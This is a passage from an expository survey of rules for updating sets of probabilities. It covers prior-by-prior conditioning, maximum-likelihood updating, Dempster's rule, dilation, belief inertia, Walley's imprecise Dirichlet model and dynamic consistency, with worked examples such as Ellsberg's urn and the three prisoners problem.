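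*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) also derives the rule, but from preferences instead of prices. It assumes that the agent uses maximin before and after learning E, and adds an axiom connecting the agent's earlier and later preferences. If the agent would be indifferent between an act f and a guaranteed payoff y after learning E, it must be indifferent beforehand between y and an act that gives f if E occurs and y if it doesn't. When every distribution in the set gives E a positive probability, only prior-by-prior conditioning satisfies this axiom.

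In the urn, the bet on red is worth 1/3 once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow. Pires's axiom then requires a bet paying 1 for red, 0 for black and 1/3 for yellow to be worth 1/3 before the draw. The bet meets this requirement, since its expected value is 5/9 − t/3, which has a minimum of 1/3 at t = 2/3. The axiom is the generalised Bayes rule with c added to every payoff.

### Events with a lower probability of zero

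Bayes' rule is undefined when the observed event has probability 0. A credal set has a related problem if even one of its members assigns the event probability 0.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin after drawing the ball, and the agent learns that the ball is black. The coin has nothing to do with the urn, so heads should still have a probability of 1/2. The called-off bet on heads has an expected value of t(1/2 − c). If c is 1/2 or less, the lowest expected value is 0, at t = 0. Every c up to 1/2 therefore solves Walley's equation, and coherence no longer selects one of them. When E has a positive lower probability, only one c solves the equation, because raising c by some amount reduces the bet's lowest expected value by at least that amount times lower(E).

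De Cooman and Zaffalon describe two ways to choose a conditional lower expectation. One, natural extension, takes the most cautious value consistent with the agent's other prices, which is the worst payoff on the observed event. The probability of heads then ranges from 0 to 1, so the agent loses all its information about a fair coin. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) treats this as a limitation of lower previsions as a model of belief. Its example is a pair of normally distributed quantities, where the first has probability 0 of taking any exact value, yet learning its value should leave us with an informative distribution for the second.

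Regular extension takes the largest solution, here c = 1/2. In effect, the agent sets aside the members that gave the event a probability of 0 and conditions the rest. This is the better answer for the coin, but it requires the agent to accept slightly more bets than coherence does. At a price of 0.4, the called-off bet on heads has an expected value of 0.1t, which is positive unless there are no black balls. Its lower expectation is 0. Walley's theory doesn't commit the agent to accept such a bet, but regular extension does if the upper expectation is positive.

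### The difference from a prior over priors

A Bayesian who isn't sure of the urn's composition can put a prior over the compositions. Suppose this prior gives probability 1/2 to an urn with no black balls and 1/2 to an urn with no yellow ones. After the report that the ball isn't yellow, red has probability 1 in the first urn and 1/3 in the second. Prior-by-prior conditioning gives the same two values, but the Bayesian also revises the probabilities of the urns. The report had probability 1/3 under the first urn and 1 under the second, so the urns' probabilities become 1/4 and 3/4. The overall probability of red is then 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Without revising the urns' probabilities, it would have been 2/3.

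The members of a credal set have no weights, so an agent that uses prior-by-prior conditioning can't make the second revision. It keeps every distribution that gave the evidence a positive probability, however small. The equal mixture of the two urns is the member with t = 1/3, and its conditional probability of red is 1/2, the same as the Bayesian's. But the set still contains the members for the two urns, and they determine the bounds.

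The gap grows as evidence accumulates. Suppose there are ten draws with replacement and none of the balls drawn is yellow. The probability of this is (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049, for the urn with no black balls and 1 for the urn with no yellow balls. The Bayesian now considers the second urn 59,049 times as probable as the first. The other agent keeps both in its set, so it may fail to learn from evidence that a Bayesian finds overwhelming.

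*On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* (Augustin and Schollmeyer, 2021) describes prior-by-prior conditioning as focusing, in contrast to revision. An agent that focuses doesn't change its general knowledge of the urn, but works out what that knowledge implies about balls that aren't yellow. In revision, the agent treats the draw as evidence about the urn itself.

Pires concedes that it may seem extreme to keep distributions that gave the evidence a very small probability, but argues that a maximin agent is already cautious, and so wouldn't reject a distribution without being sure it was wrong. Keeping them seems reasonable after one draw from the urn, since one ball is little evidence about the other 89. It is harder to accept after ten draws with no yellow ball, and even harder after a hundred.

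### Keeping only the best predictors

In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) proposed maximum-likelihood updating, which uses the evidence to select among distributions. The agent keeps only the members of the set that gave the observed event the highest probability, and applies Bayes' rule to those. The report that the ball isn't yellow has probability 1/3 + t, which is highest at t = 2/3, so the agent keeps only that distribution and ends up with exact probabilities.

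| | Prior-by-prior conditioning | Maximum-likelihood updating |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions conditioned | All, with t from 0 to 2/3 | Only t = 2/3 |
| P(red), given "not yellow" | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| P(black), given "not yellow" | 0 to 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Maximin choice between equal bets on red and black | Red | Black |

The rules give opposite advice because they correspond to different assumptions about what the bets would have paid on yellow, the outcome that didn't happen. Gilboa and Schmeidler rank two bets after an event is observed by how the agent would have ranked them beforehand if both had paid the best possible prize whenever the event didn't occur. Here both bets would also pay the prize on yellow, so the choice between red and black becomes Ellsberg's choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", in which a maximin agent prefers the bet with black. If neither bet pays on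 yellow, the choice is Ellsberg's first one, in which the agent prefers red. Gilboa and Schmeidler see their procedure as a kind of pessimism, since the agent acts as if it has just missed the best prize and is disappointed.

This justification works for the urn but not for every credal set. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, gives an example with three states. The credal set is the convex hull of three distributions: the uniform one, one split equally between the first and third states, and one split equally between the second and third. The agent learns that the third state hasn't occurred. Only the uniform distribution gave this its highest probability, 2/3, so under maximum-likelihood updating a bet that pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second is worth the same as a sure 1/2. Gilboa and Schmeidler's procedure requires the agent to have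 been indifferent between the two beforehand if both also paid the best prize, 1, in the third state. But with that prize added, the bet has a lower expectation of 1/2 and the other option has one of 2/3. A third-state prize of 2 or more would make the lower expectations equal, and Cheng uses this to find an axiom that works for all maximin preferences.

Maximum-likelihood updating can lead to very strong conclusions from weak evidence. After one ball that isn't yellow, the agent keeps only the distribution in which all 60 unknown balls are black. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over t would raise the expected number of black balls from 30 to only 35. Augustin and Schollmeyer compare this to overfitting, in which a statistician chooses a model that follows a small sample too closely. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, also considers this selection extreme and proposes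 a rule that keeps every distribution whose likelihood is above some threshold.

### Dempster's rule

Maximum-likelihood updating is closely related to Dempster's rule, which is part of the theory of belief functions that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. A belief function gives weight to sets of outcomes as well as to single outcomes. For the urn, "red" has a weight of 1/3 and "black or yellow" has a weight of 2/3, which isn't divided between the two colours. To condition on an event by Dempster's rule, we remove the outcomes that the event excludes from each set, discard any empty sets, and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. If we learn that the ball isn't yellow, "black or yellow" becomes "black" and keeps its weight of 2/3. Red keeps its weight of 1/3, just as in maximum-likelihood updating.

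In terms of upper probabilities, Dempster's rule is

upper(A | E) = upper(A and E) / upper(E).

As Gong and Meng point out, this formula is a ratio of two maximums, whereas prior-by-prior conditioning takes the maximum of the ratio. Augustin and Schollmeyer show that for belief functions and a somewhat wider class of models, a single member of the credal set reaches both maximums. The formula then gives the highest conditional probability of A among the members under which E is most likely, so the two rules coincide. They can differ outside that class. In Cheng's example, the upper probability is 1/2 for the first state and 2/3 for the observed event, so the formula gives the first state an updated upper probability of 3/4, not 1/2.

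Many people who work with belief functions wouldn't describe Dempster's rule this way. Shafer argued that belief functions are not bounds on an unknown true probability, and that treating them as bounds leads to errors when the rule combines several sources of evidence.

An agent that does treat them as bounds and bets accordingly can lose money by following the rule. Gong and Meng illustrate this with the three prisoners problem. One of prisoners A, B and C, chosen at random, will be pardoned, and A asks a guard to name one of the others who won't be. If B or C has the pardon, the guard has only one truthful answer. If A has it, the guard can name either, and says B with an unknown probability d. The guard therefore says B with probability (1 + d)/3, and given that answer, A has the pardon with probability d/(1 + d).

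Dempster's rule and maximum-likelihood updating both use the value of d that makes the guard's answer most likely. That value is 1 if the guard names B and 0 if the guard names C, and in both cases A's chance of a pardon rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Before the guard answers, someone who follows either rule would pay 0.65 for a ticket worth 1 if A is executed, since the probability of that is 2/3. After either answer, they would also pay 0.45 for a ticket worth 1 if A is pardoned. Together the tickets cost 1.10 and always pay exactly 1, so the buyer is certain to lose 0.10.

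Prior-by-prior conditioning allows every value of d, so A's chance of a pardon ranges from 0 to 1/2 after either answer. An agent with this range would pay nothing for the second ticket and so avoids the loss. But either answer replaces an exact probability of 1/3 with a wide interval, which is called dilation. According to Wheeler, dilation is the only anomaly discussed by Gong and Meng that Walley's theory does not avoid.

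## Can evidence make a credal set wider, or fail to narrow it?

An agent that conditions every distribution in its credal set can become less certain about an event no matter what it observes. This is called dilation, and it occurs in the three prisoners problem. The agent can also fail to learn, because if its set is wide enough at the start, no amount of evidence narrows it.

### A fair coin and an unknown proposition

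Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. The agent also has no idea whether a certain proposition q is true, so the probability x of q may be anything from 0 to 1. The coin has nothing to do with q, and every distribution in the set treats the two as independent:

| | q is true | q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | x/2 | (1 − x)/2 |
| Tails | x/2 | (1 − x)/2 |

An informant now tells the agent whether the coin "matches" q, meaning that it landed heads if and only if q is true. A match has probability x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, so

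P(heads | match) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x,

P(heads | no match) = ((1 − x)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − x.

Before the report, heads had a probability of exactly 1/2. Afterwards its probability ranges from 0 to 1, whether or not there was a match. Dilation doesn't require complete ignorance about q. If q is the proposition that a ball drawn from the urn of 90 is black, x ranges only from 0 to 2/3. The probability of heads then ranges from 0 to 2/3 after a match and from 1/3 to 1 otherwise.

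Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out in 1993 when this happens, and Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, restate their results in terms of correlation. Suppose an observation dilates an event E, and let H be one of its possible outcomes. If p gives E its lowest probability conditional on H, then

p(E | H) = lower(E | H) < lower(E) ≤ p(E),

so E and H are negatively correlated under p. By the same argument, they are positively correlated under any distribution that gives E its highest conditional probability. Since a credal set is convex, it must also contain a distribution between the two under which E and H are independent.

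Those conditions are necessary for dilation but don't guarantee it. Dilation is guaranteed if, for every possible outcome H, E and H are negatively correlated under some distribution that gives E its lowest unconditional probability, and positively correlated under some distribution that gives E its highest. When E has the same probability throughout the set, as heads does, every distribution gives E both its lowest and its highest probability. Dilation then occurs exactly when each possible outcome raises the probability of E under some distributions and lowers it under others. In the coin example, a match makes heads more probable if x is above 1/2 and less probable if x is below 1/2.

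### White's objection to imprecise belief

The philosopher Roger White used a case like this in 2010 to argue that an agent with no evidence about q should give it a probability of 1/2. A friend who knows whether q is true paints "q" on one side of a fair coin and "not q" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. The paint hides which side is heads. The agent sees the coin land with "q" facing up, so the agent learns that it landed heads if and only if q is true.

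White reasoned that seeing the painted word is no evidence about how a fair coin landed, so heads should keep its probability of 1/2. The agent now knows that heads and q are either both true or both false, so q must also have probability 1/2. Seeing the word is no evidence about q either, so q must have had that probability all along.

The vulnerable step is the claim that seeing "q" is irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. Someone who is 90% sure of q and sees "q" facing up should be 90% sure that the coin landed heads, so the word can be evidence about how a fair coin landed. Under the distributions in the credal set, the word is irrelevant only if x = 1/2, which is what White was trying to prove. Similarly, if the friend tosses the painted coin 100 times, "q" will come up about 50 times, and those tosses will be either all heads or all tails. The tosses that show "q" don't have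 to split evenly between heads and tails just because the coin is fair and about half of all the tosses land heads.

White also appealed to the principle of reflection, under which an agent who knows what it will believe later should believe it now. The agent knows that its probability for heads will soon range from 0 to 1, so apparently it shouldn't start at 1/2. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise belief, replied in 2010 that the two possible later states differ even though their ranges are the same. A distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.9 after "q" gives it 0.1 after "not q". The agent can't adopt its later opinion in advance because it doesn't know which of the two it will have.

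Pedersen and Wheeler trace the puzzle to confusing two notions of independence. With one distribution, two events are independent exactly when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. With a set, learning one event can change the other's probability under every distribution but leave its range the same, so an unchanged range is a separate notion from independence under every distribution. An observation that is independent of heads under every distribution can't dilate heads. The coin is independent of q in this sense, but not of the word facing up. Someone who insists that the coin is also independent of the word has the wrong credal set, because only distributions with x = 1/2 make the two independent.

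These replies explain why the range widens, but they don't solve the practical problem that an agent may have a reason to avoid looking at the evidence.

### Paying to avoid free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with one prior never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. The agent could ignore the evidence and choose as it would have without it, so choosing the best option after each possible observation does at least as well on average.

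Suppose the agent can accept or decline a bet that wins 3 if the painted coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. If the agent doesn't look at the coin, the bet is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1. A Bayesian with x = 0.9 who looks first accepts after seeing "q", when the bet is worth 2.6, and declines after seeing "not q", when it is worth −0.6. The two are equally likely, so looking raises the expected utility from 1 to 1.3. A Bayesian with x = 1/2 accepts either way, so looking doesn't change the expected utility.

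A maximin agent whose set contains every x also values the bet at 1 before it looks. Once it sees either word, the bet's lower expectation falls to −1 and the agent declines it. An agent that foresees this knows it will get 0 if it looks, so it would pay up to 1 to keep the coin covered.

No distribution in its set justifies that payment. By Good's theorem, a Bayesian with any of these values of x would expect to gain or break even by looking. The maximin agent loses because its worst case is x = 0 if it sees "q" and x = 1 if it sees "not q". It would lose nothing if it could commit beforehand to accepting the bet.

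According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Levi and Seidenfeld noticed the problem when Good's paper appeared. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a conflict with the results of Ramsey and Good. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but his method can disagree with Bayes' rule. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) accepts that Good's theorem fails and looks for another sense in which an imprecise agent can value evidence. Molinari argues that such an agent still defers to its better-informed self. This is some reassurance about the agent's beliefs, but the agent would still pay 1 to keep the coin covered.

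Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997) found in *Divisive conditioning* that, in some models, dilation persists even as the sample grows without limit.

### Why a very wide set cannot learn

Now suppose the agent is learning about a coin of unknown bias, where the bias θ is the long-run frequency of heads. Statisticians often use a Beta prior for this, whose density is proportional to

θ^(rs − 1) × (1 − θ)^((1 − r)s − 1).

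Here r is the probability of heads before any tosses, and the strength s determines how much evidence it takes to change that probability. The uniform prior has r = 1/2 and s = 2. After h heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

(rs + h) / (s + n).

For any one of these priors, the formula approaches h/n, the observed frequency, as n grows. But suppose an agent's set contains all of them, and the agent sees 6 heads in 10 tosses. The prior with r = 0.01 and s = 10,000 then gives heads a probability of 106/10,010, or about 0.011. The one with r = 0.99 and the same strength gives about 0.990. Tosses have even less effect on stronger priors, so the probability of heads can still be any number between 0 and 1, as it could before the first toss. A longer run of tosses does not narrow this range, because for any n the set contains priors with a strength far greater than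 n.

Philosophers call this belief inertia. Excluding priors that start near 0 or 1 does not prevent it, as Bradley (2022) explains in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*. If r must lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and s has no limit, the lower probability of heads is still 0.1 after 200 heads in a row, because priors with a large enough s barely change, whatever their r.

The set of Beta priors carries some information. For example, it gives one head and one tail in the next two tosses a probability of at most 1/2. The vacuous set, which contains every distribution over sequences of tosses, includes even priors that treat each head as evidence for tails. Bradley thinks inertia is the right result for the vacuous set, since an agent that assumes no connection between past and future tosses has no basis for learning. The set of Beta priors does assume a connection, so its failure to learn is harder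 to accept. Gong and Meng similarly point out that the generalised Bayes rule cannot update without prior information, however strong the data are.

Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia could also make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it first thought of a possibility before or after receiving the evidence. Xu finds this hard to accept.

### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

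Walley's solution was to fix the strength and leave only the starting point open. With r anywhere from 0 to 1, the probability of heads on the next toss then ranges from

h / (n + s) to (h + s) / (n + s).

Suppose s = 2. Before any tosses, the range is 0 to 1. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, it is 6/12 to 8/12. The model in effect adds two unseen tosses to the data, counting both as tails for the lower bound and both as heads for the upper bound. The width is s/(n + s), so it shrinks as n grows, whatever the results. Setting an upper limit on s gives the same bounds as fixing s at that limit, because the strongest priors allowed determine both bounds.

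The model is called the imprecise Dirichlet model because it uses Dirichlet priors, which extend Beta priors to more than two outcomes. Its advantage over a uniform prior is that the range of probabilities it gives an outcome does not depend on how the agent classifies the other outcomes. Suppose 6 of 10 marbles drawn from a bag are red. A uniform prior gives red a probability of 7/12 on the next draw if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 7/13 if they are "red", "blue" and "any other colour". Walley's model gives a range of 6/12 to 8/12 in both cases. Bradley reports a proof that no single prior can be insensitive to categories in this way.

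The agent still has to choose s. Bradley compares this choice to an attitude to risk, since a small s means drawing conclusions quickly. Bradley also doubts that rationality requires a particular value. But the agent must choose an exact number, and nothing in the evidence about the coin supports s = 2 over s = 3.

The model is also sensitive to possible errors in the data. Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, considers ten trials with s = 1. After 7 successes in the first nine, the lower probability of success in the tenth is 0.7. But if each report has any chance of being wrong, even one in a billion, the lower probability drops to 0. This is because conditioning keeps even the priors that make success so improbable that seven false reports are more probable than seven real successes.

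### Discarding distributions that predicted badly

Cattaneo's own rule, now known as Alpha Cut, removes those priors. The agent divides the probability that each distribution gave the evidence by the highest probability that any of them gave it, discards the distributions for which this ratio is below a threshold between 0 and 1, and conditions the rest. A threshold close to 0 gives almost the same result as prior-by-prior conditioning, while one close to 1 approaches maximum-likelihood updating. With a threshold of 0.01, the lower probability in Cattaneo's example barely changes when reports may be wrong, going from 0.701 without errors to 0.704 with an error rate of 1%.

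The table gives the range of probabilities that the next toss lands heads. The last column shows the range after applying Alpha Cut, with a threshold of 0.1, to the set of all Beta priors.

| Evidence | All Beta priors, conditioned | Walley's model, s = 2 | All Beta priors, Alpha Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 head in 1 toss | 0 to 1 | 0.333 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.667 | 0.275 to 0.872 |
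| 60 heads in 100 | 0 to 1 | 0.588 to 0.608 | 0.493 to 0.701 |
| 200 heads in 200 | 0 to 1 | 0.990 to 1 | 0.989 to 1 |

Alpha Cut can narrow a credal set that conditioning alone leaves unchanged. Bradley defends it in *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* but concedes that it satisfies only a weaker form of coherence.

A threshold can lead the agent to a certain loss in the three prisoners problem, where the guard names B with probability d when he could name either B or C. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent keeps only values of d of at least 0.8 if the guard names B, and of at most 0.2 if he names C. Either way, A's chance of a pardon is at least 4/9. The agent would pay up to 2/3 beforehand for a ticket that pays 1 if A is executed, and up to 4/9 afterwards for a ticket that pays 1 if A is pardoned, so it could spend almost 10/9 to get back exactly 1. A threshold of 0.75 or less avoids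 the loss in this problem, but whether some threshold is low enough for every problem is an open question.

Cattaneo points out that the results can also depend on whether the data arrive together or one at a time. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.1 learns that ten draws with replacement from the urn of 90 balls produced no yellow ball. If it receives all ten results together, it discards every composition with fewer than 42 black balls. If it updates after each draw, it discards nothing, because even an urn with no black balls gives each result a probability of 1/3, which is more than a tenth of the maximum.

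In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) report further faults, not all of which apply to Cattaneo's version. Their simulated agent applies the threshold to the probability of the next toss, separately for heads and for tails, whereas Cattaneo applies it to the probability of all the data. With a threshold of 0.75 and a vacuous starting set, their agent's probability range for heads is 0.75 to 1 after one head and is still the same after 200. Under Cattaneo's rule, the lower bound after 200 heads would be about 0.9986.

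The difference also matters for a sure loss that they describe. After three heads and one tail, their agent has lower probabilities of about 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails. It buys a ticket on each for 0.6, paying 1.2 in total for a certain return of 1. Cattaneo's rule avoids this loss because it leaves one set of distributions for both bets, and the lower probabilities of heads and tails in one set can't add up to more than 1.

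Another of their objections applies to both versions. With a threshold of 0.75, the agent rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair after a single head. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 solves the problem for coins but not for lotteries. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has only a 1/1,000 chance of winning, so an agent that began with a vacuous set would conclude from one draw that the lottery was rigged.

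Peden and colleagues also had their agents bet on coins of unknown bias in tests of 1,000 rounds. Alpha Cut did no better than ordinary conditioning, and both did worse than a Bayesian with a uniform prior when the coin was strongly biased. These agents used Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 3/4 on the best case, so we can infer little from the results about maximin or Cattaneo's version of the cut. An agent that used confidence intervals instead of conditioning a set of priors did as well as the Bayesian, although its prices at different times can conflict.

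### Keeping every distribution but weighting it

A threshold treats a distribution just above it as fully credible and one just below it as worthless. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, replaces likelihood with confidence as the test. The agent keeps the conditional beliefs in which it is more confident and gives up others. Prior-by-prior conditioning and maximum-likelihood updating are both special cases of this approach.

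Halpern's method keeps every distribution and gives each one a weight. When evidence arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that distribution gave to the evidence, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. Unlike Alpha Cut, this gives the same result whether the data arrive together or one at a time. In the urn example, if the weights start out equal, ten draws without a yellow ball reduce the weight of the composition with no black balls to 1/59,049.

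Suppose the agent must now bet on black or yellow for a prize of 1. Maximin over the conditioned set gives both bets a value of 0, so the ten draws haven't helped it choose. Under Halpern's rule of minimising weighted regret, the largest weighted regret is less than 0.001 for black and 2/3 for yellow, so the agent bets on black. But the agent has to give up ordinary maximin to benefit from the weights, because a lower expectation depends only on which distributions are in the set.

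## Why can updating lead a maximin agent to abandon its own plan?

A maximin agent can plan an action for a certain observation, make that observation, and then act differently, even though it has learned nothing the plan didn't allow for. This can happen when the agent updates by conditioning every distribution in its credal set. The urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones is a simple example.

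Suppose the agent receives 1 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the organiser announces this, and the agent bets on red or black for the same prize. With a plan to bet on black, the agent wins if the ball is black or yellow. With a plan to bet on red, it wins if the ball is red or yellow. These are Ellsberg's second pair of bets. The lower expectation is 2/3 for the black plan and 1/3 for the red plan, so the agent plans to bet on black.

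The organiser now announces that the ball isn't yellow. Prior-by-prior conditioning gives red a lower probability of 1/3 and black a lower probability of 0, so the agent bets on red.

| If the ball isn't yellow | Lower expectation before the draw | Lower expectation after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose the colour | 1/2 | 1/2 |

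An agent that can randomise changes its mind too. Its best plan is still to bet on black, but after the announcement it prefers to toss the coin.

These reversals can cost an agent money whatever the ball's color, if it doesn't foresee them. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that pays 1 on red or yellow. It would pay 0.3 to exchange this for a ticket on black or yellow, which raises its lower expectation from 1/3 to 2/3. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it would pay another 0.3 to change back, which raises its lower expectation from 0 to 1/3. It has then spent 0.6 to hold the ticket it started with. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay 1, so the agent has spent 0.3 on an exchange that made no difference.

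### Why a single prior cannot produce the reversal

For an agent with one distribution, the plan to bet on black has an expected value of

P(yellow) × 1 + P(not yellow) × P(black | not yellow).

For the plan to bet on red, only the last factor changes, to P(red | not yellow). So if red is the better bet after the announcement, betting on red was also the better plan beforehand. The same holds for any set of possible observations, because a plan's value is the average of its values after each observation, weighted by each observation's probability.

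A maximin agent minimises the whole sum before the draw but only the last factor afterwards. For a bet on black, that factor is lowest when the urn has no black balls. But such an urn has 60 yellow balls, so before the draw the chance of winning the yellow prize makes up for the missing black balls. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it can no longer win that prize, and conditioning leaves the prize out of the calculation.

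The agent has violated dynamic consistency, the principle that an agent should find one plan at least as good as another now if it will find it at least as good whatever it learns. If the ball is yellow, the two plans are equally good, and if it isn't, the agent prefers to bet on red. It should therefore have found the plan to bet on red at least as good as the other from the start.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) gives an example in which the agent changes its mind whatever it observes. The agent must predict a quantity that is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, after seeing a signal whose connection with the quantity is completely unknown. Before seeing the signal, the best plan is to predict 1 whatever the signal turns out to be, which is wrong with probability 1/3. After either signal, the probability of 1 can be anything from 0 to 1,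 so the agent tosses a fair coin to choose its prediction, as it knew in advance it would.

### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining that the agent plays against a bookie who wants the agent to lose and chooses a distribution from the credal set. The agent's best strategy depends on when the bookie chooses.

Suppose the bookie must fix the urn's contents before the draw. If he leaves out the black balls to spoil a bet on black, he has to put in 60 yellow ones, and the agent will probably win on yellow. The agent can guarantee 2/3 by planning to bet on black, and it has no reason to change this plan after the announcement.

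Now suppose the bookie can wait until he and the agent both know that the ball isn't yellow. He can then leave out the black balls without having to pay out on the yellow ones. The announcement helps him more than it helps the agent, whose best strategy against him is to toss a coin, which guarantees 1/2.

Applying maximin before the observation is the best strategy against a bookie who chooses the distribution before it, and applying maximin after conditioning is the best strategy against one who chooses afterwards. Grünwald and Halpern see no real inconsistency as long as the agent knows which game it is in. If the set contains only one distribution, the bookie has nothing to choose, so the two games are the same.

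Agents seldom face an actual bookie, as Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge, but the games show which worst case each method guards against. For the urn, this counts against conditioning, because somebody filled the urn before the draw and the announcement can't change its contents. An agent that switches to red guards against an urn whose contents could still depend on the announcement.

### When to condition and when to ignore the evidence

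Against the early bookie, the best plan is sometimes to ignore the observation. Grünwald and Halpern prove that this happens when, for every probability distribution the set allows over the quantity that matters, the set also contains a joint distribution that gives the quantity those same probabilities and makes it independent of the observation. The bookie can then make the observation useless by choosing such a joint distribution, so no plan that uses the observation can guarantee more than the best plan that ignores it.

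The painted coin meets this condition. Heads has probability 1/2 under every distribution in the set, and the set includes the distribution with x = 1/2, under which the word facing up is independent of how the coin landed. So the best plan is to accept the earlier bet on heads whichever word comes up, although an agent that conditions on the word would decline it.

Ignoring the word also gives the agent more accurate probabilities in the long run. An agent is calibrated if, across all the occasions when it reports a given range of probabilities, that range matches the frequencies that are actually possible. An agent that conditions on either word always reports that heads has a probability between 0 and 1, but the coin lands heads half the time, so the agent is not calibrated. An agent that ignores the word reports exactly 1/2 and is calibrated.

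Sometimes neither method gives the best plan. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host chooses between the other two with unknown probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern add a small penalty for switching. With this penalty, a contestant who ignores the host keeps the original door and misses the car with probability 2/3.

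As in the three prisoners problem, a contestant who conditions concludes that the car is behind the original door with probability between 0 and 1/2. The contestant then switches slightly less than half the time and misses the car about half the time. The best plan is to always switch, which misses the car only a third of the time.

Conditioning does give a best plan if the credal set is rectangular.

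### Rectangular sets

A set of distributions is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the possible observations with any members' conditional probabilities after each observation always gives a distribution in the set. The urn's set is not rectangular when the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. Given that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red is 1/3 if the urn has no yellow balls and 1 if it has 60. A rectangular set would also have to include the distribution that combines the first case's zero probability of yellow with the second case's conditional probability of red, which makes red certain.

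We can make the set rectangular by adding the missing combinations. Let t determine the probability of yellow, as before, and let a separate number t′, also between 0 and 2/3, determine the conditional probabilities. Then

P(not yellow) = 1/3 + t,

P(red | not yellow) = 1 / (1 + 3t′),

P(red) = (1/3 + t) / (1 + 3t′).

When t′ = t, the probability of red is the correct 1/3. When t′ and t differ, it can be anything from 1/9 to 1. The larger set gives the bet on "red or yellow" a lower expectation of 1/3 and the bet on "black or yellow" a lower expectation of 0. The agent now plans to bet on red, and still prefers red after the announcement.

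Consistency follows because, in a rectangular set, the worst case after one observation places no limits on the worst case after another, or on the probabilities of the observations. We can therefore calculate a plan's lower expectation by first finding its lower expectation after each observation, then taking the lowest average of these values that the observations' probabilities allow. If one plan's lower expectation is at least as high as another's after every observation, it must also be at least as high overall.

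*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) proves that rectangularity is also necessary for dynamic consistency if an agent's preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage and it considers every observation possible. Such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates by prior-by-prior conditioning. Similarly, an expected-utility agent is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates its one prior by Bayes' rule.

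In the urn example, however, achieving consistency this way means discarding the one fact about the colours that the agent knew exactly, that 30 of the 90 balls are red. The rectangular set includes a distribution in which red is certain. The agent also no longer chooses as Ellsberg expected. It prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", although only the second has a known chance of winning.

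A more confident agent has the same problem. Epstein and Schneider consider one that thinks the urn has between 15 and 45 black balls. With its original set, "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/2. The smallest rectangular set containing it lowers "black or yellow" to 4/9 and leaves "red or yellow" at 1/2, so the ranking reverses. They conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

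Rectangularity also depends on what the agent expects to learn. The urn's original set is rectangular for the observation "red or not red". Every member gives red a probability of 1/3, and black's share of the remaining probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so the set already contains every combination. An agent that expects to learn whether the ball is red can therefore keep its original set and still be consistent. To choose a set, the agent must know in advance which question its observation will answer.

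In some settings a rectangular set is the natural starting point. One of Epstein and Schneider's examples is a quantity that rises or falls by 1 at each step, where the agent knows only that the probability of a rise lies in a given interval. Suppose the interval is from 0.4 to 0.6. If nothing connects the steps, the probability can be 0.4 at one step and 0.6 at the next, and the resulting set is rectangular. If the agent knows that the probability is the same at every step, this set is too large. For a bet that pays 1 if the next two steps go in opposite directions, the lower expectation is 0.48 if the probability can't change, but only 0.4 in the rectangular set.

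Epstein and Schneider reply that the set of distributions an agent considers possible can differ from the set that represents its preferences. The second set also reflects how the agent reasons backwards from its later choices. On this view, the agent can know that red has a probability of 1/3 and still decide using a set that allows any value from 1/9 to 1. But then this set no longer represents the agent's uncertainty alone, and a bet on red with known odds has a lower expectation of only 1/9.

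### Keeping to the plan

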